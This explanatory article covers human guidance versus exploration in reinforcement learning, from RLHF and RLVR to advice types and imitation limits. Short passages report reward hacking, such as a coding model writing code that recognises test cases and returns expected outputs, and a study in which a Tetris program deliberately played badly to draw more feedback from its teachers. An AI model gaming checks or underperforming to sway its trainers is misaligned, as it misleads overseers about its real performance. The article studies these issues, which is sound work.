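# Human guidance and autonomous exploration in reinforcement learning from human feedback

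## Learning from people and learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by acting and receiving a number, called the reward, that scores how well it did. Nobody has to tell the agent which actions are right. It tries some of them, and training raises the probability of those that led to more reward. Engineers have used the method to balance poles on moving carts, play video games and, since about 2019, improve the text that language models write.

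People can guide this learning by showing the agent how to do the task, giving it advice, correcting it, rating its attempts or picking the better of two. When the reward comes wholly or partly from human judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. The name usually refers to learning from ratings and preferences, but demonstrations and advice are also human feedback in a broad sense. All of them raise the question of how far an agent that learns from people can get beyond what those people know.

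### The parts of the problem

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a very simple agent, a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the agent's current situation, here the temperature of the room. An *action* is something the agent can do, here turning the heater on or off. The *reward* is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. At the start, the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many runs, heating a cold room brings more reward than heating a warm one, so the policy shifts towards turning the heater on below 70°F and off above it.

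The agent's aim is a high *return*, meaning the total reward over a whole run, so an action that pays nothing now can still be the right one. Many algorithms give later rewards less weight, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

When γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The policy and the world both involve chance, so the goal of training is to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over all the runs a policy could produce.

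The agent cannot know the return of something it has never done. To collect reward, it should repeat the best behaviour it has found so far (*exploitation*). To learn whether anything better exists, it has to try actions with unknown results (*exploration*), and many of those trials will turn out worse. Without exploration, the agent can get stuck with the first tolerable habit it finds, but if it only explores, it never uses what it has learned. A common but rather crude compromise is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with some small probability. A program that learns from a fixed set of labelled examples does not face this dilemma, because its choices do not determine which examples it sees.

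### A maze with two exits

A small invented maze makes the problem precise. It has five junctions in a row with two possible turns at each, giving 2⁵ = 32 possible paths. A human adviser knows of an exit worth 6 and recommends one turn at every junction. An agent that takes the other turn all five times reaches a different exit, worth 10, that the adviser doesn't know about. Every other path leads to the exit worth 6. The state is the agent's position in the maze, an action is a turn, and the return is the value of the exit.

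An agent that turns at random takes all five unrecommended turnings with probability (1/2)⁵, or once in 32 runs on average. After 32 runs it has only about a 64 per cent chance of having reached the better exit, and it needs 95 runs for a 95 per cent chance. The agent learns nothing from near misses, because a path that departs from the advice at four of the five junctions returns 6, the same as a path that follows the advice at every junction. Researchers call a reward of this kind *sparse*.

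The advice is not wrong. It leads reliably to the exit that the adviser knows.

### RLHF in three steps

In the usual RLHF set-up for a language model, the state is a prompt, such as a user's question, and the model's whole answer counts as a single action. A *rollout*, one complete attempt at a task, is one prompt with one answer. The policy is the model, which assigns a probability to every possible answer. Unlike the thermostat's policy, which starts at random, this one starts out already trained to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. People wrote much of that text, so human influence is present before anyone gives feedback.

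Such a model continues text, which is different from answering a question. Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had no further training, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about governors, executive orders and a note on the calendar for 2009. The Allen Institute for AI trained a Llama 3.1 model further to build Tülu 3 405B. Given the same words, Tülu named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

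The standard recipe for getting from one to the other has three steps. OpenAI established it in 2022 with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

1. **Example answers.** People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains to reproduce them. This is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), a form of imitation. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples.
2. **A reward model.** The fine-tuned model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people say which they prefer. A second model, the *reward model*, trains on these comparisons until it can predict them. Its output for any prompt and answer is a single score. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts here.
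3. **Reinforcement learning.** The language model answers a fresh batch of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The second and third steps were added partly for practical reasons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey that shares the main title *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with Lambert's book, point out that good written answers are expensive to collect, and that for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is no single correct answer to copy. Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. In their example from a public dataset, someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, and needed no skill at writing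 answers to make that choice.

To turn such choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction.

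The model learns from answers that people wrote in the first step, supervised fine-tuning, and from answers it produced itself in the third, reinforcement learning. This change matters more for exploration than the formula does, because a good answer that no person would have written can now earn a high score. That requires the model to produce the answer and the reward model to rate it accurately, and neither is safe to assume. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and Liu and colleagues warn that a policy can drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses without producing better answers. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, which reduces this risk but also limits how far the model can explore.

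### A checking program in place of the reward model

For some tasks, a program can check whether the result is right, for example by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one or by running code against tests. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses such a check as the reward, typically 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. Lambert, who took part in the work that introduced the term in 2024, summarizes the training as a cycle of sampling several answers to each question, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating this with the same questions. The training does not use human examples of how to reach the answer or human preferences between correct solutions.

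Developers generally use both methods on the same model. Tülu 3 was fine-tuned on about a million examples, most of them machine-written, then trained on about a million preference pairs, and then trained with RLVR on around 10,000 prompts. So a model has normally received a lot of guidance before RLVR begins.

RLVR has the same problem as the maze, in a severe form. A widely used algorithm for it, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to one problem and gives each an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. Suppose an agent in the maze learns this way from groups of eight runs. If one run reaches the better exit and the rest reach the exit worth 6, the average return is 6.5. The better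 run gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4, so the update strongly favours the better exit. If all eight runs end at the exit worth 6, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. For an agent turning at random, this happens in about 78 per cent of groups.

*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same collapse as a critical failure of RLVR, in which the model gets no update from a problem when every attempt at it is wrong. Problems that the model always solves are equally useless. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only the training problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. This uses computing power efficiently, but it also concentrates training on problems that the model can already solve sometimes.

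### What guidance gives and what it costs

An agent that starts with a decent policy avoids a long period of mostly failed attempts, which can break things outside a simulator. The maze as described doesn't show this benefit, since even a random path earns 6. Suppose instead that 30 of the 32 paths ended in a fall, leaving only the recommended path and the one to the better exit. An agent turning at random would then fall in 30 out of 32 runs on average, while an agent that followed the advice would never fall. Language models provide a less dramatic example. Lambert notes several indications that reinforcement learning for reasoning became workable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards, which suggests that trial and error needed a starting policy that was already fairly capable.

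The drawback follows from a limit on all learning by trial and error. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes this limit for RLVR: "the policy can only improve on trajectories it has already sampled". If a successful attempt has probability p under the current policy, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average to see it once. Guidance changes p. Suppose mild advice leads the agent in the maze to take the recommended turning three times in four. The chance that it takes the five unrecommended turnings in a row that lead to the better exit drops from 1 in 32 to (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. An agent that always follows the advice will never see that exit.

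Human guidance trades off against exploration. Guidance saves trials and avoids harm, but it also changes which actions the agent tries, and the agent learns only about those.

Guidance does not always narrow the search. If someone urged the agent just as mildly towards the other turnings, it would reach the better exit with probability (3/4)⁵, or in about one run out of four. Lee and colleagues did something similar with mathematics problems. They had a language model write two short hints for each problem, each naming a technique such as the Pythagorean theorem, without solving the problem or checking the hints. Each training attempt then received one of the hints at random, or none. A small model, Qwen3-4B, trained this way with eight attempts per problem, solved 48.9 per cent of problems at the first try, averaged over five benchmarks, up from 40.2 per cent before training. Ordinary GRPO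 needed 32 attempts per problem to reach 48.7 per cent, so the hints barely improved on the best accuracy but cut the computation for training to roughly a third. Hints picked at random worked better than the hints ranked best, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from variety in the attempts. Because the hints came from a model and not from people, the experiment is stronger evidence that guidance can widen the search than it is for any particular way of using human advisers.

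### Two ways for it to go wrong

An agent that settles on the adviser's exit gives up 4 points on every later run, and it can't detect the loss from its own experience because 6 is the highest return it has ever had. This example includes a better exit by design, but in a real task possibly nobody knows whether one exists. A *novel strategy* is a successful way of doing the task that is absent from the human data and advice, or very improbable under them. The hope of finding one is the main argument for letting an agent depart from what people have shown it.

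The opposite failure is to find a novel strategy that people would reject. If the path to the exit worth 10 runs through someone's garden and the reward doesn't account for trampled flowers, the agent can earn the full 10 by doing something people would object to. An adviser might steer the agent away from that path for a good reason that the reward leaves out. Replacing human judgement with an automatic check does not remove the danger. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) credits RLVR with a more consistent signal than human preferences give, but lists *reward hacking*, earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose, among the method's problems. For instance, a model learning to program could write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs without calculating them.

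In both cases the agent left the recommended path and its return went up. People cannot tell from the return alone whether the agent made a discovery or exploited a loophole. Someone has to look at how the agent earned the return, or design a reward that already accounts for whatever people would object to.

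## Forms and amounts of human involvement

People can be closely involved in an agent's training by sending signals often or by sending signals that each determine much of the agent's behaviour. For example, a driving instructor can comment on every manoeuvre while the learner does all the steering. If the instructor grabs the wheel, even just once, the learner has no control over the steering for those few seconds.

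The number of signals is therefore a poor measure of how far guidance narrows the search. In the maze with two exits, suppose the adviser recommends a turning at only one of the five junctions and the agent always obeys. Sixteen of the 32 paths remain open, but none leads to the exit worth 10, because reaching it requires taking the turning the adviser would not recommend at every junction. If the adviser instead scored each finished run out of ten, the agent would receive a signal after every run and could still try all 32 paths.

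### What each kind of signal leaves open

Researchers have used "advice" and "feedback" for almost everything a teacher can do. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) proposed a clearer division. A demonstration requires the teacher to carry out the task, and advice is anything the teacher can communicate without doing so. *General advice*, such as a set of if-then rules, does not depend on the agent's current situation and usually comes before learning starts. *Contextual advice* concerns the situation the agent is in. They call it feedback if it is about an action already taken, and guidance if it is about an action still to come. This is a narrow sense of guidance, since in the broad sense every form of teaching guides the agent. Feedback is *evaluative* if it only judges the action, and *corrective* if it also indicates what would have been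 better.

They arrange these forms along a line. Autonomous learning is at one end, where the agent has only a reward function and its own trials. Demonstration is at the other, where the teacher controls what happens. For a robot that has to cross a room to reach a door, a slightly finer version of their order looks like this:

| Form | What a person might do | What the agent still has to find out | Usual point of entry |
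|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Ask it to reach the door without hitting anything | The whole route | Reward |
| Preference | Pick the better of two crossings | How every other crossing compares | Reward, through a reward model |
| Rating | Call a crossing, or a single turn, good or bad | What would have been better | Reward, value estimates or policy |
| Correction of direction | Call for "more to the left" | How far to the left | Policy or action choice |
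| Instruction for one action | Call for a 30-degree left turn now | Every other action | Any stage |
| Takeover of control | Steer it round a table, then let go | The rest of the crossing | Action choice |
| Full demonstration | Steer it all the way to the door | Other routes, and how to recover from mistakes | Policy, through imitation |

The order is only rough. A detailed enough goal can constrain behaviour more than a single instruction does, and a few thousand preferences can constrain it quite tightly. The order also depends on the number of available actions. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compare evaluative and informative advice in bits. A verdict of right or wrong carries one bit, while a recommendation of one action out of *n* carries log₂ *n*, which is three bits when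 there are eight actions. With only two actions, as at a junction in the maze, both signals carry the same information, because "wrong" identifies the correct turning.

Ratings and instructions differ in timing. A rating arrives after the agent has acted, so the agent has to make a mistake before anyone can point it out. Najar and Chetouani note that an agent learning from ratings still needs trial and error, although it can stop searching once it has tried an action that earns approval. An instruction comes before the action, so it can avoid the failed attempts. With either signal, the agent still controls its own movements, since a designer can let it disregard an instruction. But when a person steers the robot, it carries out the command whatever its policy would have chosen.

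Some forms of guidance needed far more labels than others in a robotics comparison. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a goal without collisions, with a reward only on arrival or collision. For each form, they collected labels, trained a model to predict them, and used its predictions to steer the robot in every second training run until they stopped guiding it. Learning failed without guidance. It succeeded with 50 to 100 demonstrated actions, 350 to 500 corrections such as "further clockwise", or several thousand ratings of good or bad.

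The ranking was partly different in their other task, a simplified game of billiards. Corrections worked about as well as the same number of demonstrated actions, while verdicts again needed more labels, about five times as many as corrections. Schiavi and colleagues suspect that demonstrations did so well in the walking task because heading straight for the goal nearly solves it, and a few examples are enough to teach that. A simple programmed rule for walking towards the goal performed about as well as the demonstrations. The number of labels each form needs therefore depends partly on the task.

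### Where the signal enters learning

The same signal can have quite different effects depending on how the designer uses it. In Najar and Chetouani's classification, advice can change the reward, the agent's value estimates, its policy, or only the action it takes at that moment. A *value estimate* is the estimated return that will follow if the agent takes a given action in a given state.

Suppose the adviser in the maze example marks every recommended turn +1 and every other turn −1, and the designer multiplies these marks by a weight β before using them.

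If the marks are added to the *reward*, they accumulate over the run. Following the advice throughout returns 6 + 5β, and the path to the better exit returns 10 − 5β. The two returns are equal when the weight β is 0.4. With any larger weight, training favours the adviser's exit even after the agent has found the better one.

If the marks are added to the *value estimates*, only the mark for the next turning counts. On the way to the better exit, an agent that has already learned correct estimates from the maze's own rewards compares 10 − β for the unrecommended turning with 6 + β for the recommended one. It follows the adviser only when β is above 2, which is five times the weight needed when the same marks are added to the rewards. Najar and Chetouani report experiments in which human marks worked better when the agent treated them as immediate judgements of an action than when it summed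 them over the future. This makes sense if people already consider long-term consequences when they judge an action, because summing their marks would then count those consequences several times.

To change the *policy*, the designer can estimate from the marks how the adviser would act and multiply the adviser's probabilities by the agent's. If the agent's own experience gives the unrecommended turning a probability of 0.9 and the adviser would take it with probability 0.2, the products are 0.18 for that turning and 0.08 for the other, which rescale to about 0.69 and 0.31. If the agent's own probability rises to 0.99, the combined probability is about 0.96, so the adviser's influence shrinks as the agent's evidence grows.

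The last option, *decision biasing*, leaves the agent's estimates alone. The agent takes the suggested action, or chooses from a short list of suggestions, and learns from the result. In the maze, this makes the better exit harder to find, but if the agent reaches it, the exit still counts for the full 10, with no mark from the adviser to outweigh it. Decision biasing limits what the agent tries without changing how training scores the result. Advice in the reward, by contrast, can lead the agent to abandon a novel strategy it has already discovered.

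### What people do when they teach

These methods all need an assumption about what a person means by a signal, and people often mean something else. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) let people train a simulated robot by giving it rewards. The participants rewarded past actions, as the algorithm required, but they also used rewards to steer what the robot would do next. If someone praises a robot for turning to face a bowl because they hope it will pick the bowl up, a standard algorithm credits the praise to the turn, and the robot may learn to keep facing bowls.

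Thomaz and Breazeal then changed the robot so that people could also guide its next action, and in a second user study it learned significantly better on several measures. This may be because guidance leaves the robot fewer actions to try, and because a separate channel for guidance should make the remaining rewards mean what the algorithm takes them to mean. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, also observed that people adjust their teaching as they form an idea of how the robot learns, so a reward late in training may not mean the same as an early one.

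Bignold and colleagues directly compared scoring and instructing. They recruited 20 university students with no experience of machine learning for the Mountain Car task, in which a car with too weak an engine to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Ten students could judge the car's last action with a yes or a no, which added 1 to its reward or subtracted 1. The other ten could recommend accelerating left or right, and the car followed the recommendation. All the students had half a second per step to respond but didn't have to, and they stopped when they thought the car had learned or when they got tired of it.

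The students who recommended actions were almost twice as accurate as the other group, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. They also advised on more than twice as many steps (p = 0.037, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4 times in 100). They advised on nearly twice the share of available steps, but the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues count it as significant only because they set their threshold at 0.1146, well above the usual 0.05. Both groups said they were content with how much time they had given, so the study is stronger evidence for people's greater accuracy when recommending actions than for a preference for doing so.

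Part of the gap in accuracy probably comes from the task. In Mountain Car, the best action usually stays the same for many steps in a row, so a recommendation that arrives a moment late is still correct. A late "yes" may reinforce a different action from the one the person meant, especially early on, when the car's choices are nearly random. Recommendations might lose this advantage in a task where the right action changes at every step. The experimenters had also explained the best solution to everyone beforehand, so the results show how accurately people pass on a strategy they know to be good. They don't cover confident teachers who know only a mediocre strategy.

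Two-thirds of the judgements in the yes-or-no group were positive, and none of the ten students gave more negative judgements than positive ones. Other studies have also found that people give more positive feedback than negative. When people give feedback mostly to approve, it is unclear how an algorithm should interpret their silence.

### What silence means

In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), volunteers trained a virtual dog to chase away rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the screen, the dog ran towards one of the four edges, and the volunteer could reward it, punish it or do nothing. In 93 training sessions, the trainer usually responded to both correct and incorrect actions. In 125, the trainer usually rewarded correct actions and ignored incorrect ones. In only 6 sessions, the trainer usually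 punished incorrect actions and ignored correct ones, and in 3 the trainer rarely responded at all.

These proportions depend heavily on who does the teaching. Loftin and colleagues had recruited some experienced dog trainers, who often learn to reward good behaviour and avoid punishing bad behaviour. When they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to do the same task, the workers responded to both correct and incorrect actions in about 86 per cent of the sessions in the first three studies. Replacing the dog with a robot made no significant difference.

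To interpret silence, Loftin and colleagues model the trainer with three probabilities. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action they consider correct with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after one they consider incorrect with probability μ⁻. This gives

P(silence | correct action) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | incorrect action) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

A trainer who mainly rewards might have μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. Silence then follows a correct action 14 per cent of the time and an incorrect one 86 per cent of the time. If the dog doesn't know which of the four edges is right, its choice starts with a 25 per cent chance of being correct. One silence lowers that chance to about 5 per cent. If the trainer mainly punishes, with the two silence rates swapped, one silence raises the chance from 25 to about 67 per cent. When the two rates are equal,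 silence carries no information.

Loftin and colleagues' algorithm I-SABL estimates the trainer's habits during training. It can do this by checking how often the trainer stayed silent in situations where explicit feedback has already identified the correct action. They compared it with SABL, a simpler version that treated silence as uninformative. I-SABL learned the complete task in 50 per cent of sessions and SABL in 23 per cent. Both used the same feedback buttons, so the gain came from extracting more information from the same kind of teaching. In an earlier study, SABL had learned the complete task in 53 per cent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 per cent for two algorithms that treated feedback as a number to maximise.

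A wrong assumption about what a trainer's silence means can be worse than no assumption. In a simulated grid world where a program acted as a trainer that mainly gave rewards, an agent that took silence for approval failed to learn the task in most runs. The number of explicit signals is also a misleading measure, because I-SABL learned mostly from silence when the simulated trainer mainly punished. With that trainer it needed only about 15 explicit signals on average, against 39 with one that responded to nearly everything, though it took more steps to identify the task (76 against 44).

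### An agent's behaviour changes the teaching

How much a person teaches can depend partly on how the agent behaves. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues tested whether an agent could get more feedback from people by playing badly. They had 79 students teach a program to play Tetris by rewarding or punishing where it placed each piece. The program learned to predict the feedback for each possible placement. For 19 students, it always chose the placement with the highest predicted feedback. For 30 others, it made worse choices whenever the student's feedback became less frequent. For the remaining 30, it made worse choices on a schedule copied from another student's session, so its bad play did not depend on their own behaviour.

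Knox and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the frequency of feedback across all participants with usable data. Learning did differ, but contrary to the idea, the program that always chose its best placement ended up clearing more lines than either of the others. Among only the students who had trained a competent player, feedback was more frequent in the group whose program reacted to inattention, but the difference was only marginal (p < 0.1), with 10 students in that group and 16 in the comparison group. The evidence that exploration attracts more teaching is therefore suggestive at best.

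More feedback does not necessarily help. Knox and colleagues suggest that feedback on poor placements mostly teaches the program to tell bad moves from mediocre ones, but it needs to tell the best move from the second best. The bad play may also have frustrated people and made their feedback worse. Knox and colleagues also doubt that "exploration" is the right word, because the program chose weak moves to influence the person, not to find out whether the moves were good.

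### Spending a fixed number of hints

Human attention is limited. Bignold and colleagues point to earlier studies in which people grew bored and frustrated when an agent kept asking them questions. This suggests that a teacher who can give only a limited number of hints has to decide when to give them.

In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor studied a teacher that can suggest actions to a student learning a game, but only a limited number of times. They compared several rules for deciding when to give advice in Mountain Car and Pac-Man, and found that the same amount of advice had different effects on learning depending on when the teacher gave it.

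The timing of hints can matter a lot. Suppose a game involves 100 decisions, a wrong choice at any of five of them loses the game, and the student gets each of these five right half the time. If a teacher with five hints uses them on the first five decisions and none of those is dangerous, the student's chance of surviving stays at (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. If the teacher saves the hints for the dangerous decisions and the student follows them, the student always survives. One way to find these decisions is to compare the estimated values of the best and worst available actions. When the gap is small, almost any choice will do and a hint is wasted. A hint is also wasted if the teacher waits until the student has learned to handle the danger.

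The quality of the adviser matters as well as the timing, and a high average score does not guarantee good advice. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) examined budgeted advice in Pac-Man and found that a teacher's *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of its scores divided by their mean, was important for choosing whom to take advice from. For example, a teacher averaging 3,000 points with a standard deviation of 300 has a coefficient of 0.1. One averaging 3,200 with a standard deviation of 1,600 has a coefficient of 0.5, so it is more erratic despite its higher average.

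In both studies of advice budgets, the teachers were programs. A program that has learned Pac-Man can calculate the gap between its value estimates at every step and never gets tired. A person would have to notice that a decision is important, know what to suggest, and give the advice before the situation changes. Some people might be good at this, but experiments with programs cannot measure how well people do it. They do show that the timing of advice can matter a great deal when the teacher can judge it.

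Simulated teachers have a similar weakness in the other comparisons. In the grid world, they followed the probabilities that I-SABL assumes, which favoured the algorithm, whereas some of the volunteers changed their habits midway. In Loftin and colleagues' two volunteer studies, about 8.5 per cent of the explicit feedback was wrong, which some participants blamed on mixed-up buttons or bad timing.

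Schiavi and colleagues likewise used programs to supply the labels when they compared demonstrations, corrections and verdicts. They also tested human corrections by labelling 500 actions themselves, which took less than 40 minutes, or about five seconds per label. The resulting policy steered a real robot through obstacle courses with only minor scrapes. This suggests the method is practical, but the people giving the corrections had designed it and knew what kind of corrections it needed. It is still unclear how many useful corrections someone without that knowledge would give in the same 40 minutes.

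## Imitation and the limit set by the demonstrator

A full demonstration usually leaves the agent less to find out for itself than other forms of guidance do. The simplest way to learn from one is *behavioural cloning*, which labels each state with the action the demonstrator took there and trains the agent to predict that action from the state. The agent needs no reward and doesn't have to act during training. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe a project in which a hiker carried cameras along a forest trail. The researchers labelled the images with the hiker's walking directions, trained a neural network to predict the direction from the image, and used it to fly a small quadrotor down the trail.

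A common measure of how badly the learner predicts the demonstrations is

loss = −(1/n) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where n is the number of examples and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the learner's policy gives to the demonstrated action aᵢ in state sᵢ. A demonstrated action with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, one with 0.9 adds 0.11, and one with 1 adds nothing. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model uses the same loss, with the text so far as the state and the next word as the action.

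### Small mistakes that compound

A clone can predict almost every demonstrated action and still do the task badly. The demonstrations only cover states that the demonstrator reached. One mistake can take the clone into a state they don't cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further from the demonstrations.

Suppose a clone steering a car makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps while it is on the road, and its first mistake takes it off the road, where it gets every remaining step wrong. Over 100 steps it will make about 4.9 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if it could always recover immediately. Over 200 steps the average is about 18.8, so doubling the drive nearly quadruples the number of mistakes.

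*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general bound. If the loss at each step is at most 1 and the clone errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. Some tasks reach this worst case, but the excess grows more slowly where mistakes are easy to undo.

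More demonstrations may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart around a video-game track that floats in space by copying a human expert. The clone kept falling off at about the same rate however many laps they added, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. In a Super Mario game, their expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The clone often got stuck against obstacles, a position the expert never got into.

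Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert does the task, and the learner trains on the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner does the task, usually with mistakes, and the experimenter records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken.
4. The learner trains again on all the examples collected so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

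With one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after 15. In the Mario game, DAgger travelled about 3,000 units through stages that averaged a little over 4,200 units in length, much farther than plain cloning. It did slightly better when the expert took over some of the time in early rounds, possibly because the dataset otherwise filled with examples of Mario stuck in the same place.

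One drawback of DAgger is that the expert has to keep working during training and judge situations they would not have got into. DAgger also widens the range of states in the data without widening the range of strategies. If the learner in the maze with two exits strays from the recommended path, the adviser labels the next junction with the recommended turning, and the run ends at the exit worth 6.

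### The argument for a ceiling

Even a clone that never drifts off course seems to have an upper limit. Verma (2026) argues in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that a language model that imitates a demonstrator can at best become as good as the demonstrator.

1. Training rewards only agreement with the demonstrator.
2. Agreement is greatest when the learner behaves exactly as the demonstrator does.
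3. The same behaviour earns the same return.

If all three hold, perfect training produces a learner with the demonstrator's return and no more.

Behavioural cloning, by definition, trains an agent only to match the demonstrator, since no reward appears in the loss. An action better than the demonstrator's counts as an error, just as a worse one does. Learning from people's ratings can avoid this limit. In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) report that an agent called Deep TAMER learned a task from ratings and then outperformed the people who had given them.

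The claim about identical behaviour is right for a single demonstrator. If that person makes a particular mistake one time in ten, the loss is lowest when the clone makes it equally often. With several demonstrators, the clone fits the average of their choices, which may not match how any of them behaves. The developer can also run a modified version of the trained policy, for example one that always takes the most probable action.

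A learner that behaves the same way as the demonstrator earns the same return if it faces the same task from the same starting points. But a learner with less information than the demonstrator may be unable to behave the same way, however long it trains. In that case, the highest return it can achieve can be well below the demonstrator's.

The premises also assume perfect training, so the conclusion does not follow for real clones, which are imperfect. Most departures from a good demonstrator make a clone worse, but a clone that fails to reproduce the demonstrator's mistakes will outperform the demonstrator.

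### Averaging away scattered errors

Suppose 100 experts face the same position in a game. Sixty choose the best move and the other 40 make various mistakes. A clone that fits them perfectly gives the best move a probability of 0.6. If it samples from its probabilities, it plays the best move 60 per cent of the time. If it always takes its most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote, it plays the best move every time. But if 60 of the experts shared one mistake and the other 40 found the best move, a clone that samples would play the best move 40 per cent of the time, and one that takes its most likely move would never play it.

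Developers adjust this with a setting called *temperature*, written τ. The usual method raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and lower values favour the more likely moves. If two moves have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.1 raises the first to about 0.98.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a clone can beat every expert in its data. They first proved that a clone using plain sampling can't do so if every expert is equally likely to supply the example in any situation. Its expected reward is then the average of the experts' expected rewards, which can't exceed the highest of them. If the experts each contributed mainly where they were strong, even a clone using plain sampling might beat them all.

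At a low enough temperature, a clone can beat a single expert who knows the best action but sometimes acts at random, because the best action is still the most likely. It can also combine experts with different strengths. Suppose two players choose among four moves, and one is perfect in openings but random in endgames, while the other is random in openings but perfect in endgames. If the two phases are equally common, each player finds the best move 62.5 per cent of the time. A clone trained equally on both gives the best move a probability of 62.5 per cent in either phase, and each of the others 12.5 per cent. If it samples from these probabilities, it does no better than either player, but if it picks the most likely move, it always plays the best one.

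Researchers tested whether a model can surpass the players it imitates by training small language models on records of human chess games from Lichess. The models learned to continue the text of a game, without seeing a board or being told the rules. Each model was trained only on games by players rated up to a set limit, then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to get a rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, but the model limited to 1500 did not exceed its limit.

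Zhang and colleagues suspect that the games of players rated up to 1500 were not varied enough. The moves in that dataset were less diverse than in the other two, which fits the theory. But they could measure diversity only in positions that occurred many times, which excludes most of the middle game, and three models are too few to establish the cause.

The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. For the model limited to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23 to 30 per cent. The model seems to have improved by no longer blundering rather than by finding a new way to play chess. Zhang and colleagues say their results are no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those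 of a human expert.

### Inferring a goal from ranked demonstrations

Unlike cloning, *inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from the demonstrations and then trains an agent to maximise it. In principle, the agent could pursue the demonstrator's goal more effectively than the demonstrator did. But the usual methods look for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, as Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. If the demonstrator drives slowly, the inferred reward may therefore favour driving slowly.

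Their method, T-REX, also uses a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. If someone ranks a slow lap below a medium one and a medium lap below a fast one, a reward that increases with speed explains the order, and an agent trained on that reward can drive faster than in any of the three laps. T-REX trains a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, using each demonstration's total predicted reward as its score. An agent then learns by reinforcement learning from the predicted rewards alone. It can outperform the demonstrator because the ranking adds information about which behaviour is better, which the demonstrated actions alone lack.

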